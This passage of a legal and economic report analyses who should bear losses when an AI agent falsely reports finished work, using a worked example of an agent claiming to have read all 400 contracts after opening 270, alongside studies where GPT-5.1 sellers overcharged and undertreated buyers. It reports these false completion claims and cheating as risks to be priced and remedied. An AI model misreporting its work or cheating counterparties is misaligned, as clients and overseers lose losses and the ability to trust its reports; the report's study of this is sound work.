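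These results give a client little reason to expect that competition or the vendor's reputation will prevent false reports. The case for liability is less clear, because the experiment enforced it perfectly. Sellers under liability could not undertreat, whereas a real vendor can do so and hope to escape payment. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets, because courts may be unable to verify the outcome and buyers' own behaviour may affect it. A vendor that expects to pay 3.75% of the loss is closer to the experiment's sellers with no safeguard than to those under liability.

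Verifiability may also work better for contract review than it did in the laboratory. A driver who sees the replaced part still does not know whether the car needed it, but the client in the worked example knows that it needed all 400 contracts read. The client can tell from a log of 270 opened files that it did not get what it paid for, and it can use the log to demand a refund. Buyers in the experiment could not demand one.

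In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play a similar game, and the agents behaved much like the human cheats. With one round and no safeguards, sellers with no stated goal always planned to undertreat and overcharge, and no buyer would trade with them. Under liability, every buyer traded, although these sellers still overcharged. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, a 2025 simulation, also found that all AI buyers traded under liability while most AI sellers overcharged.

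Over 16 rounds, most of Erlei and Meub's buyers traded because prices fell, even though sellers given no goal kept trying to cheat them. Verifiability brought little benefit, and the effects of reputation were mixed. Telling the sellers to care only about fairness, or about the total payoff to both sides, nearly eliminated undertreatment and overcharging in most versions of the game. This suggests an agent's goals can matter more than the market's rules. But the prompts asked the models for a game strategy, so the results may not apply to how agents report ordinary work.

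### When the customer can also prevent the loss

Parties other than the vendor can also prevent a loss. The review firm could count the files in the log, and the client could keep its own calendar of renewal dates. If the vendor expects to bear a fraction s · d of the loss, its customers bear the rest, 1 − s · d. Each side would need to bear the whole loss to have the full incentive to take care, but the two fractions always add up to one, so an even split gives each side only half that incentive. Economists call this problem *double moral hazard*.

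Shavell describes the extreme case, in which victims who receive full compensation have no reason to take care. A review firm that could recover all $40,000 from the vendor would not bother to count files.

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, use this problem to explain why warranties cover only part of a buyer's loss. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, describe the best warranty as a balance between the seller's incentive to build in quality and the buyer's incentive to use the product carefully. They also show that a warranty covering two periods can sometimes give both sides the full incentive. Their argument assumes that neither side can readily observe the other's care. Logs may weaken that assumption for AI agents, because they record what the agent opened and, if the vendor keeps access records, whether the customer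 ever looked.

If a court or arbitrator can observe care, it can avoid splitting the loss. Suppose the vendor bears the whole loss unless the firm failed to count the files in the log, in which case the firm bears it. The firm will count the files, because a few minutes' work protects it against a $40,000 bill. The vendor knows this and expects to pay for any losses that still occur, so it also has the full incentive to take care. Shavell, again crediting Brown, shows that this works whenever the standard matches the best level of care. The reverse rule also works. If the vendor pays only when it falls short of a standard, it will meet the standard, and the firm will take care because it bears the remaining losses.

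These rules require someone to know what good care looks like, and there is little agreement yet on how closely a business should check an agent's work. Parties that fear an unfair verdict may take excessive precautions. The rules also don't control how much work people give to agents. A vendor that has met its standard of care has no reason to refuse risky jobs. A customer that has met its own standard and expects full compensation has no reason to keep its most valuable contracts away from the agent. Shavell shows that no rule based only on care can correct both problems.

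He also mentions a more radical solution, in which the vendor pays the state for the harm and the customer bears its own loss. Each would then face the full $40,000. However, a customer who receives nothing has little reason to prove the report was false, so fewer false reports would probably be detected.

An older and simpler approach is to make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. In the worked example, rereading the 130 contracts would cost the firm about $650. The vendor could automatically compare the number of opened files with the number in the report, for every customer, at almost no cost per job. On this view, the vendor should pay for losses from unopened files.

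The principle is attractive because it gives one party a clear responsibility. Its weakness, as Shavell points out, is assuming that one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. The vendor's file count would not reveal that an agent had opened a contract but misread the renewal clause. The firm may be better placed to catch that error, since it knows which clauses are expensive to miss. The principle therefore works better for a specific kind of failure than for a whole job.

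### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study whether to hold an AI's developer or its operator liable. The operator in their model is an expert, such as a lawyer or doctor, who uses AI to advise a client. In the worked example, the operator would be the review firm. The developer in their model sells the AI directly, without a separate vendor.

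The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, which pays the expert more but may harm the client. An AI system recommends one of them. Sometimes the recommendation rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is a *hallucination*, which the researchers treat as a coin toss that may still be right. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable than existing technology, but nobody else can see whether it has. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, but this catches only some hallucinations. A bad outcome also hurts the expert's reputation.

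If the expert is liable, it checks exactly when checking is worthwhile, because it pays for its mistakes. But the developer makes no improvements, since customers cannot see them and will not pay extra for them, and the expert pays for the harm.

If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the system. But the expert can follow a doubtful recommendation and leave the developer to pay, so the expert often checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues also find that an expert who cares a lot about their reputation and knows they will not check may be too cautious and avoid the AI altogether.

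The better rule can therefore change as the technology improves. Making the expert liable can be better only while the AI is good enough to use but unreliable enough to be worth checking. Once the AI is sufficiently reliable, developer liability is always better, because it encourages further improvement and little is lost if the expert stops checking. In the researchers' numerical example, a liable expert checks when the AI is between about 14% and 89% reliable. Developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65% reliability, which means the AI is right about 83% of the time, counting lucky guesses. These values are illustrative, so they don't show which rule is better for current agents.

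De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked the recommendation. This encourages the expert to check, but sometimes only to shift the blame. The expert must also be able to prove that it checked, and perhaps that it found nothing wrong. When the AI is so reliable that the expert no longer checks, the developer escapes liability and has no reason to improve the AI further. Sharing the loss is another compromise, but the larger the expert's share, the less the developer invests.

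The case for developer liability depends on customers being unable to see how reliable each system is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if customers could see this, making the expert liable would give both sides the right incentives, because the developer could charge more for a better product. Independent tests of finished agents might therefore achieve some of what developer liability is meant to do. In their model, the parties cannot reallocate the loss by contract, though the researchers note that some developers already use disclaimers that may reduce their responsibility.

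The model also doesn't let the AI say that its own answer is unreliable, which is a gap when applying it to false completions. A liable developer would gain from such admissions even if its agent finished no more jobs than before. A liable firm would also value them, but, as with accuracy, the developer would profit from providing them only if customers could tell honest agents from dishonest ones before buying.

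### Vendors that cannot pay

A liability rule has little effect on a company that cannot afford to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party *judgment proof* if it cannot pay the full amount it legally owes. If the vendor has $10,000 in assets and no insurance, a $40,000 judgment costs it no more than a $10,000 one, even if its contract does not cap its liability. Shavell (2005) explains that such parties take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. A small vendor might therefore accept jobs that a richer competitor would refuse.

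The problem could be worse for AI agents because many customers use the same agent. If a software update made the vendor's agent skip files for a week, 50 customers might each lose $40,000. A vendor with $1 million in assets could pay any one of them in full, but only half of the $2 million total.

One remedy is to require vendors to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can sell the service. This gives them more to lose, but it may also exclude small companies whose agents are worth having. Another remedy is to make a richer company pay what the vendor cannot. De Chiara and colleagues assume in their own model that everyone can pay, but they cite a 2005 study by Hay and Spier in which making manufacturers cover their customers' shortfall could be desirable. In the worked example, if the vendor could pay only $10,000, the developer would owe the other $30,000. This would give the developer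 a reason to care about false completions, but it earned only $40 from the job and may have known nothing about the contracts. It might respond by raising prices for everyone or refusing to supply small vendors.

A vendor with little money can still have a reason to report honestly. If customers catch 25% of false reports, the vendor needs to lose only $2,000 for each one caught, or $800 if customers pay $300 for each admitted failure. A company with $10,000 can afford either amount for a single job, if it still has the money when the customer claims it.

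## What standard AI contracts say

Under standard AI contracts, a vendor often loses nothing when a customer discovers that a report is false. Clifford Chance explains that many businesses still use agents under contracts written for passive software that humans control. The customer usually bears the risk of what the agent does, even if the customer configured it correctly.

### What the large developers promise

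In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. It does not guarantee accurate content, and it makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of output. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to online terms. The site's automated summaries indicate that the new version still limits damages to twelve months' payments and excludes consequential loss. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts the latter exclusion on 292 of the 352 platforms the site tracks.

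Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and were still in force when ConductAtlas captured them in October 2026. Anthropic expressly declines to promise that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Its customers must decide when a person should review the output and must warn their own users not to rely on factual assertions without independently checking them. The warning applies to an agent's account of its work as well as to its findings, since a statement such as "All 400 contracts read" is also a factual assertion.

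Google Cloud warns in its July 2026 service terms that its generative AI services may produce inaccurate output and are not meant to satisfy a customer's legal or other obligations. It offers more protection for the downloadable products it classes as Premium Software, guaranteeing for a year that they will match their documentation, provided the customer reports a fault within 30 days of discovering it. A deadline that starts at discovery would suit false completions well, but the only remedy is repair, replacement or a refund.

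| Business terms | Promise about output | Usual limit on damages | Limit for preview products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 version | None on accuracy | 12 months' payments | No liability |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | None | 12 months' fees | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower |
| Google Cloud, July 2026 | None on accuracy | Based on fees | $25,000 or the usual limit, whichever is lower |

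The last column matters because companies often release new agent features as previews. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit for its previews. If the review firm's agent were a preview under those terms, the most the firm could recover would fall from $6,000 to $1,000.

All three companies also offer an *indemnity*, a promise to cover what a customer has to pay if a third party sues the customer. These indemnities cover claims that the output infringes intellectual property, with several exceptions, but not claims that the work was wrong.

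### Terms written for agents and individuals

Some newer clauses deal with agents directly. Google Cloud added terms for agentic AI services in April 2025. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, it extended both its list of prohibited uses and the customer's duty to indemnify Google for breaches to cover AI agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions of its agentic features, including its personal agents, Dots. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing what the agents do.

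Clauses about an agent's actions fit an unauthorised purchase better than a false report of completed work. In the worked example, the agent caused the loss by leaving 130 contracts unopened, which is hard to describe as an action on the firm's behalf. The general clauses about output still cover the false report. A duty of oversight could also count against the firm, because a missed renewal is expensive and a careful reviewer might have checked which files the agent opened.

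People who use an agent through a personal subscription have less protection. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, they use output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI limits damages to the greater of $100 and twelve months' fees. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October, make users responsible for all of an agent's actions and tell them not to rely on those actions without independent confirmation. Anthropic excludes even direct losses as far as the law allows, and limits any remaining liability to the greater of $100 and six months' fees. Google's consumer limit, as quoted by ConductAtlas, is the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees. If an employee of the review firm had used a $20-a-month personal plan for the 400 contracts and had subscribed for a year, they could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic.

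### How the clauses defeat a claim

Suppose the firm has compensated its client and claims the $40,000 from the vendor, whose terms resemble those of the large developers. The firm must first show that the vendor broke a promise. If the vendor promised only that its product would match its documentation, the firm would need to find a passage there that the agent's behaviour contradicted, such as a statement that the agent reads every file it receives. A general description of the agent as a tool for reviewing contracts would probably not be enough.

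The vendor can also reply that the firm had agreed to check the output. This argument is strong if the firm could have counted the files in the log, but weaker if the vendor did not share the log.

Even if the firm proves a breach, the vendor can argue that its contract excludes this kind of loss. Anthropic's exclusion mentions lost profits, "anticipated savings" and the cost of substitute services. A vendor with the same wording could call the $40,000 a lost saving, because the client would have saved that money by ending the supply contract. It could also treat the $650 for another reviewer to read the remaining 130 contracts as the cost of a substitute service. The firm could answer that the clause excludes these items only when they are indirect, which is a possible reading of the wording.

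Under *Hadley v Baxendale*, a vendor could be liable for consequential losses if the customer told it about the renewal dates beforehand. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms exclude such losses even when the company knew they were possible, so a vendor with similar terms would not be liable for them.

The liability cap matters only if the claim gets past these obstacles. In OpenAI's agreement, the cap equals what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that caused the liability. Under the same formula, if the firm were a new customer that had paid its vendor only $500 before the false report, it could recover at most $500. The cap also applies to all claims together, so a firm that lost two renewals in a year could not recover $6,000 for each.

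OpenAI lifts the cap and the exclusion in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An agent's false report would probably not count as either by itself. The customer would need evidence about the people at the company, for example that they knew the agent invented completion reports and still sold it for long reviews. Customers rarely have such evidence when they decide whether to bring a claim.

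Recovering the fee can also be difficult. OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable, and business customers must dispute an invoice within 30 days of its date. A customer that discovers a false completion on day 60 may well have missed that deadline. It might still claim damages, but only in arbitration, and the sum may be smaller than its legal costs.

### Where the $40,000 ends up

The firm is in a difficult position because its contracts with its client and its vendor differ. It promised the client that it would check 400 contracts, and the client can hold it to that whether a paralegal or an agent read them. The vendor's contract may contain no similar promise.

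The table shows how different terms would divide the $40,000, ignoring fees and legal costs. Each case assumes that a court or arbitrator enforces the contracts as written. Cases in which the vendor promised an accurate report also assume that the firm can prove the report was false.

| Firm's contract with the client | Vendor's contract with the firm | Client bears | Firm bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
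| Firm owes the full loss | Accurate report promised; $6,000 cap | $0 | $34,000 | $6,000 |
| Firm owes the full loss | Same, but consequential loss excluded | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Firm owes the full loss | No promise about output | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Firm owes at most its $2,000 fee | Accurate report promised; $6,000 cap | $38,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Firm owes at most its $2,000 fee | Same, but consequential loss excluded | $38,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

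The rows with an exclusion apply only if the firm's loss counts as consequential. If it counts as direct, the exclusion has no effect and the vendor pays what it would with only a cap. When the firm owes the full loss, this classification changes the vendor's payment by $6,000.

The firm can protect itself by capping its liability to the client, but the client, who knew least about the agent, then bears most of the loss. The vendor also pays less, $2,000 instead of $6,000, because the firm has less to recover. Clients with bargaining power may refuse the cap, especially if they believe they are paying for professional judgement.

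The vendor has a similar problem with the developer. Suppose it has 100 customers like the firm, each paying $6,000 a year, and spends 8% of that revenue on the developer's model, as in the example. If a fault in the model made the agent skip files for all of them, the vendor could owe its customers up to $600,000 under its caps, while the developer's liability to the vendor would be capped at $48,000. Caps based on fees therefore shrink at each step up the chain, even when the developer caused the problem. Under terms like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, the vendor might not recover even the $48,000, because the developer did not promise that the output would be accurate.

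Some vendors pass the developer's warnings on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* gives a clause from three software agreements. The clause binds the customer to Anthropic's commercial terms and repeats the warning to check factual assertions. IPsoft, which sells automation software, refers to the usage policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in its terms for generative AI. In the example, such a clause would warn the firm about the agent's reports, but the client would see only the finished review.

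The client might avoid the chain by suing the developer for negligence. If it succeeded, the vendor could still bear the loss. OpenAI's business customers agree to indemnify it against third-party claims related to the applications they build and to their content, which includes output. The false report would count as the vendor's content, even though OpenAI's model wrote it. OpenAI's cap does not apply to indemnities, so the vendor could owe the whole $40,000, although its own contract with the firm limits its liability to $6,000. Anthropic's customers give a narrower indemnity, for claims related to the data they supply and to prohibited uses, but it is also uncapped.

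### The arguments over who should pay

Vendors argue that they cannot sell inexpensive services if every mistake exposes them to unlimited damages. The vendor in the example keeps $460 per job after paying for the model and before other costs, so one $40,000 claim would use up what it keeps from 87 jobs. Morgan Lewis adds that vendors find this exposure especially hard to accept when losses appear long after delivery. Vendors also point out that customers influence the results. If the client had supplied unreadable scans or left a contract out of the folder, the agent could have missed the clause through no fault of the vendor.

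Customers reply that the vendor chose to use AI, picked the model and is in the best position to test it. As Morgan Lewis describes their view, the vendor should take responsibility for a security flaw in AI-written code just as it would for a human programmer's mistake. The review firm could add that the vendor can test the agent on thousands of jobs, which the firm cannot do before buying it, and that the firm may not know when the vendor changes the underlying model.

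The vendors' arguments support some limit on damages, but they do not justify refusing all responsibility for the agent's account of its own work. The client's inputs had no effect on whether the sentence "All 400 contracts read" matched the log. The vendor can have a reason to ensure accurate reports without facing unlimited liability, since the $2,000 penalty calculated earlier is well below the $6,000 cap. The disclaimer therefore undermines honest reporting more than the cap does, because it can reduce the vendor's penalty to zero.

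Clifford Chance suggests that large customers negotiate for AI-specific warranties, higher liability caps and rights to audit the agent, but accepts that this may be impossible with off-the-shelf products. It expects suppliers to offer better terms as more businesses adopt agents, as happened with online software. Until then, customers with little bargaining power have to rely on limiting what the agent may do and reviewing its important decisions.

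### Dividing the risk by control

Morgan Lewis proposes a compromise in which each party bears the risks it controls. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification, using approved tools and testing the result properly. The customer is responsible for its data and instructions, changes it makes after delivery, use of the work outside the agreed purpose, and decisions it makes without an agreed review. If a vendor builds a financial model correctly, for example, the customer bears the loss from feeding it bad data or acting on it without the required sign-off.

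According to Morgan Lewis, the market has not settled on one approach. Broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, but customers increasingly challenge them when a vendor uses AI to perform a contracted service. The vendor and the firm using its AI could reasonably disagree about which category applies. The vendor would say it sells access to a tool, and the firm would say it paid $500 for a review of 400 contracts.

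If the vendor did agree to review the contracts, it is responsible for the unopened files because the work did not meet the specification. The exception for an agreed safeguard complicates this. If the contract required the firm to review the agent's work before passing it on, and the firm did not do so properly because the report gave it no reason for concern, the vendor could use that failure as a defence, even though its own agent's false report helped cause it.

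Whether this defence is fair depends on what the firm had agreed to do. If it had agreed to compare the number of files in the log with the number in the report, it could have done so whatever the report claimed. If it skipped this check, its excuse is weak, because the check was meant to test whether the report was true.

The defence looks much weaker if the firm had agreed to read any contracts that the agent marked as unread or uncertain. The agent marked none, so the firm had nothing to read. The agent's false report made this safeguard fail, and the vendor should not benefit from that. The same applies if the firm had agreed to review the finished summary and did so, because the summary would not reveal the gap.

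A sample check is harder to classify. Suppose the firm had agreed to reread 20 randomly chosen contracts against the summary but did not. The contract with the missed clause had only a 5% chance of being among the 20. Making the firm bear the whole loss would punish it for skipping a check that would probably not have caught the error. Morgan Lewis would exclude the vendor's liability where a claim "results from" the customer's failure to perform a safeguard, but the connection between the skipped check and the loss is weak here. The parties could avoid this argument by agreeing in advance that a skipped check counts against the customer only if it would probably have revealed the problem.

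A sensible rule would apply the exception only to checks the customer could have made without relying on the agent's report. The vendor would have to provide the evidence for such a check, usually the log, and could not blame the customer for failing to look at a log the vendor had withheld. The customer would still have a reason to take care.

Under this division, the firm would still bear most of the $40,000 loss. Morgan Lewis would keep ordinary defects under the general cap and set higher caps for specific risks, such as breaches of confidentiality or data protection. Its examples do not include false statements about completed work. If the general cap applied to those statements, the vendor would pay $6,000 and the firm $34,000, as in the first row of the table. However, the vendor could no longer use a general disclaimer to avoid paying.

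The principle of control also applies between the vendor and the developer. Only the developer can train the model to report its work accurately, so a contract based on control would make the developer bear some of the cost when its model is known to overclaim. Under the standard terms, the developer owes the vendor nothing for the missed clause, and a vendor that pays nothing for false reports has little reason to look for a more honest model. The firm has much more reason to look for one, but it has no contract with the developer and may not know whose model it is using.

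## When courts and statutes move the loss

The contracts in the worked example leave most of the $40,000 loss with the review firm, or with the client if the firm has capped its liability. A court can move the loss if it finds a duty that the contracts did not exclude or a statute that overrides them. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, and the closest decided cases concern chatbots, search summaries and trading software.

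### Whose statement the report is

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claimant must show that the agent's statement counts as a company's. The usual starting point is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply within 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, even if he had already flown. But its answer linked to a page showing that the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel.

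Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision does not bind other courts. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision also offers little guidance on disclaimers, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. A vendor defending a false completion would submit its contract.

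A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), heard a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. A summary had linked a publisher to subscription traps run by unrelated businesses, though none of the web pages Google cited made that link. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

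Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people are normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. The summary made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

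The court also found that Google could have compared the summary with its source pages. A vendor's task is easier because it only has to compare the agent's report with the log.

However, the Munich case concerned a company harmed by a statement about it, whereas the client in the worked example was harmed by believing a statement. The court granted an injunction but did not award damages. Vendors' contracts also contain the warnings that the court found missing from the summary. Google said it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

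In September 2026 another German court, in Aachen, followed the Munich ruling after Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that the doctor had told Google about the error twice and Google had declined to act. A Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case, where the AI text stayed close to the search results. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) concludes that a provider is more likely to be liable the further an AI's answer departs from its sources. On that reasoning, liability would be more likely for an overclaim, which departs from its source completely.

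English courts would probably ask who appeared to be speaking. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding statement of July 2026, which Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes as final. The Taskforce expects courts to attribute a chatbot's words to the business that presents it as speaking with the business's authority, and thinks the developer of the model or application is unlikely to count as the speaker. The review firm would therefore be responsible for what it told the client, but it could have trouble attributing the agent's original report to the vendor, especially if the vendor had labelled the report as unreviewed AI output.

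### Whether "done" is a statement of fact

A claim for misrepresentation normally requires a false statement of fact. The Munich court asked whether evidence could prove the statement true or false. "All 400 contracts read" clearly passes that test, since the log disproves it. "The review is complete" is less clear, because it could mean only that the agent judged its work sufficient. But English courts have held since *Smith v. Land and House Property Corp* (1884) that an opinion can imply that the speaker knows facts to support it. An agent that had left 130 contracts unopened had no such facts.

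A report can also mislead without being false. The tribunal's test in *Moffatt* covered representations that were "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading". That would probably include the earlier example of a GPT model that truthfully reported compiling 221 files but didn't mention that it had left 85 unopened.

A completion report may also come too late to support a misrepresentation claim in English contract law, which usually concerns a statement that persuaded someone to enter a contract. The customer has already hired the agent when the report arrives, whereas Moffatt heard from the chatbot before he bought his tickets. The customer would therefore normally sue for breach of contract or for *negligent misstatement*, a form of negligence that covers careless statements. Under *Moffatt*, negligent misstatement requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, carelessness in making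 it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

### Whose knowledge counts

A statement can be negligent even if nobody knew it was false. Fraud is different in this respect, and a fraudulent supplier may lose the protection of its liability cap, as happened in the English outsourcing case *BSkyB v. EDS* (2010). But if an agent invents a completion report, there may be no person who knew it was false.

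The leading case on how courts assess knowledge when an automated system acts is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, uses the case to examine this question. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused a trading program to sell Ethereum for about 250 times its market price. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other side knew they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the program's author knew when writing it and upheld the trades. The minority asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have recognised an error.

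In the worked example, the majority's approach would favour the vendor, because its programmers had never heard of the client's contracts. The minority's approach would favour the firm, because anyone who saw a log of 270 files beside a report of 400 would know that something was wrong. IMDA treats it as an open question whether either approach applies to AI agents, because the program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules and the dispute was about mistake in contract. It worries that focusing on the programmer would let companies escape liability because their agent behaved unexpectedly. The minority's approach would make commercial deals less certain, because their validity could depend on what a judge considers reasonable.

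The Taskforce's approach to fraud may offer a way around the problem. According to A&O Shearman, fraudulent misstatement requires a person who knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and who intended others to rely on it. That person need not have reviewed the output if people were sufficiently involved in setting the AI's objectives or deploying it. The firm could therefore argue that a vendor was reckless if the vendor's own tests had shown that the agent often overclaimed on long jobs and the vendor sold it for such jobs anyway.

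This gives vendors a reason not to test their agents for overclaims, since the results could be used in a lawsuit as evidence of what they knew. A court could treat the failure to test as negligence, but a finding of negligence would normally leave the liability cap in place.

The log of opened files is better evidence, at least of what the agent did not read, than a line in the agent's written reasoning such as "I will skip the rest". IMDA warns that such reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

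### Negligence and financial loss

A client suing the vendor or developer for negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

The duty is the hardest part to establish because courts in the United States and England usually reject negligence claims for pure economic loss. They do so partly because one careless statement can reach very many people. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York case about accountants who had certified a false balance sheet, Judge Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The same concern applies to a model whose answers reach millions of people.

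Statements are an important exception. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for the accuracy of a statement can owe a duty to a person who relies on it. But the bank that gave the careless credit reference won, because it had supplied the reference "without responsibility". Modern AI terms contain similar disclaimers. The client never agreed to the vendor's terms, but a clear disclaimer could still help the vendor show that it had not taken responsibility for the report.

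The exception also covers only people the speaker had in mind. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. Many US courts apply a similar limit from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. They ask whether the supplier of the information meant to guide the claimant or a limited group that included the claimant. The client would argue that a vendor selling to contract-review firms knows the firms' clients will rely on the results. The vendor would reply that it supplied a tool to the firm and left the firm to decide what to tell its clients.

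Singapore's courts apply the same basic test to financial loss as to other kinds of harm. In the leading case, *Spandeck v. DSTA* (2007), a builder complained that the official certifying its work had undervalued it. The court found that the official owed the builder no duty of care, largely because the building contract already gave the builder another way to resolve the dispute. A vendor could similarly argue that the client chose to contract only with the review firm and should seek its remedy from that firm.

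The Taskforce is more willing to find a duty when a tool has a narrow purpose. It says, for example, that the developer of software that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. False completions in contract review are also likely and hard to detect, but a missed renewal causes financial loss rather than the physical injury caused by a missed tumour. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

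It also suggests that an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates that address risks of harm. This could discourage a vendor from fixing an agent that overclaims. A&O Shearman finds the suggestion somewhat surprising but thinks vendors will still issue updates, because withholding them could itself be careless and would lead to more claims.

If the client can establish a duty, the other elements are easier to establish. According to IMDA, the law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Financial loss from an unread contract is easy to foresee, even if nobody expected the agent to claim it had read the contract. Some of the paper's contributors go further and argue that companies that use agents have accepted the risk of unpredictable behavior, because agents are known to behave that way.

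Causation is also easier to prove here than in many AI cases. The Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce sees possible "liability gaps" where nobody can prove why an autonomous system acted as it did. Here the client needs to show that an honest report would probably have prevented the loss, not why the agent stopped at 270, and the firm had ample time to read the rest. Even if the comparison is with an agent that had read everything, the 83.2% detection rate reported by Smyth and colleagues is well above the 50% threshold for a civil claim, though that rate comes from different work.

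Failing to keep the log may hurt a defendant. The Taskforce thinks courts could draw inferences against a company whose missing records created the uncertainty. Similarly, the tribunal in *Moffatt* accepted the passenger's figure of $380 for each flight because Air Canada, which knew its own fares best, produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

The review firm is much easier to hold liable. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a professional is probably negligent if they use AI without overseeing its output, or adopt an unfamiliar system without investigating it properly. Keeping the use of AI from a client may also breach the professional's duty. A firm that passed on the agent's summary without looking at the log would have trouble defending itself.

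### Sales law and hidden defects

Nearly every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods. Its rules on acceptance fit false completions well. A buyer who accepts goods after a reasonable opportunity to inspect them can no longer reject them. But the buyer can later revoke acceptance if a defect substantially reduces the goods' value to the buyer, and the buyer reasonably accepted them because the defect was hard to find or because of the seller's assurances.

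The worked example meets both conditions. The missing work was hard to see in the finished summary, and the sentence "All 400 contracts read" was an assurance that discouraged anyone from looking. Under the Code's official comments, it does not matter whether the seller gave the assurance in good faith, so the buyer does not have to argue about whose knowledge counts.

The buyer must act within a reasonable time after it discovers the defect or should have discovered it. Sixty days would often be soon enough, although a vendor that supplied the log could argue that the firm should have counted the files on the first day. A buyer that fails to notify the seller in time loses every remedy for the breach. The buyer normally has four years from delivery to sue, whether or not it knows about the defect, and the contract can shorten this to one year.

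If Article 2 applied, the firm could recover its $500 by revoking acceptance. It could also claim further losses the vendor had reason to foresee, unless the contract excluded them.

But Article 2 covers goods, which it defines as movable things. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods, as in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), but online access to an agent looks more like a service. When a contract includes both goods and services, courts usually ask which part is more important. The client bought a review, which is plainly a service. The firm paid for work that an agent performed on the vendor's computers, so a court would probably treat that contract as one for services too.

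Ordinary contract law would then apply. The client could still claim damages for work the firm promised and did not do, but it would lack the Code's clear right to undo an acceptance it gave because of a false assurance. Some courts borrow Article 2's rules for contracts outside its scope, though a client cannot count on this.

### Liability without fault

Product liability lets an injured person recover damages without proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies these rules to software, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. As IMDA notes, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into their own laws.

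The directive would remove several of the client's problems. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so the client could also have a claim against the developer of the model inside an agent.

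But the directive does not cover the client's loss. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss. A company that lost $40,000 on an unwanted supply contract therefore has no claim under it.

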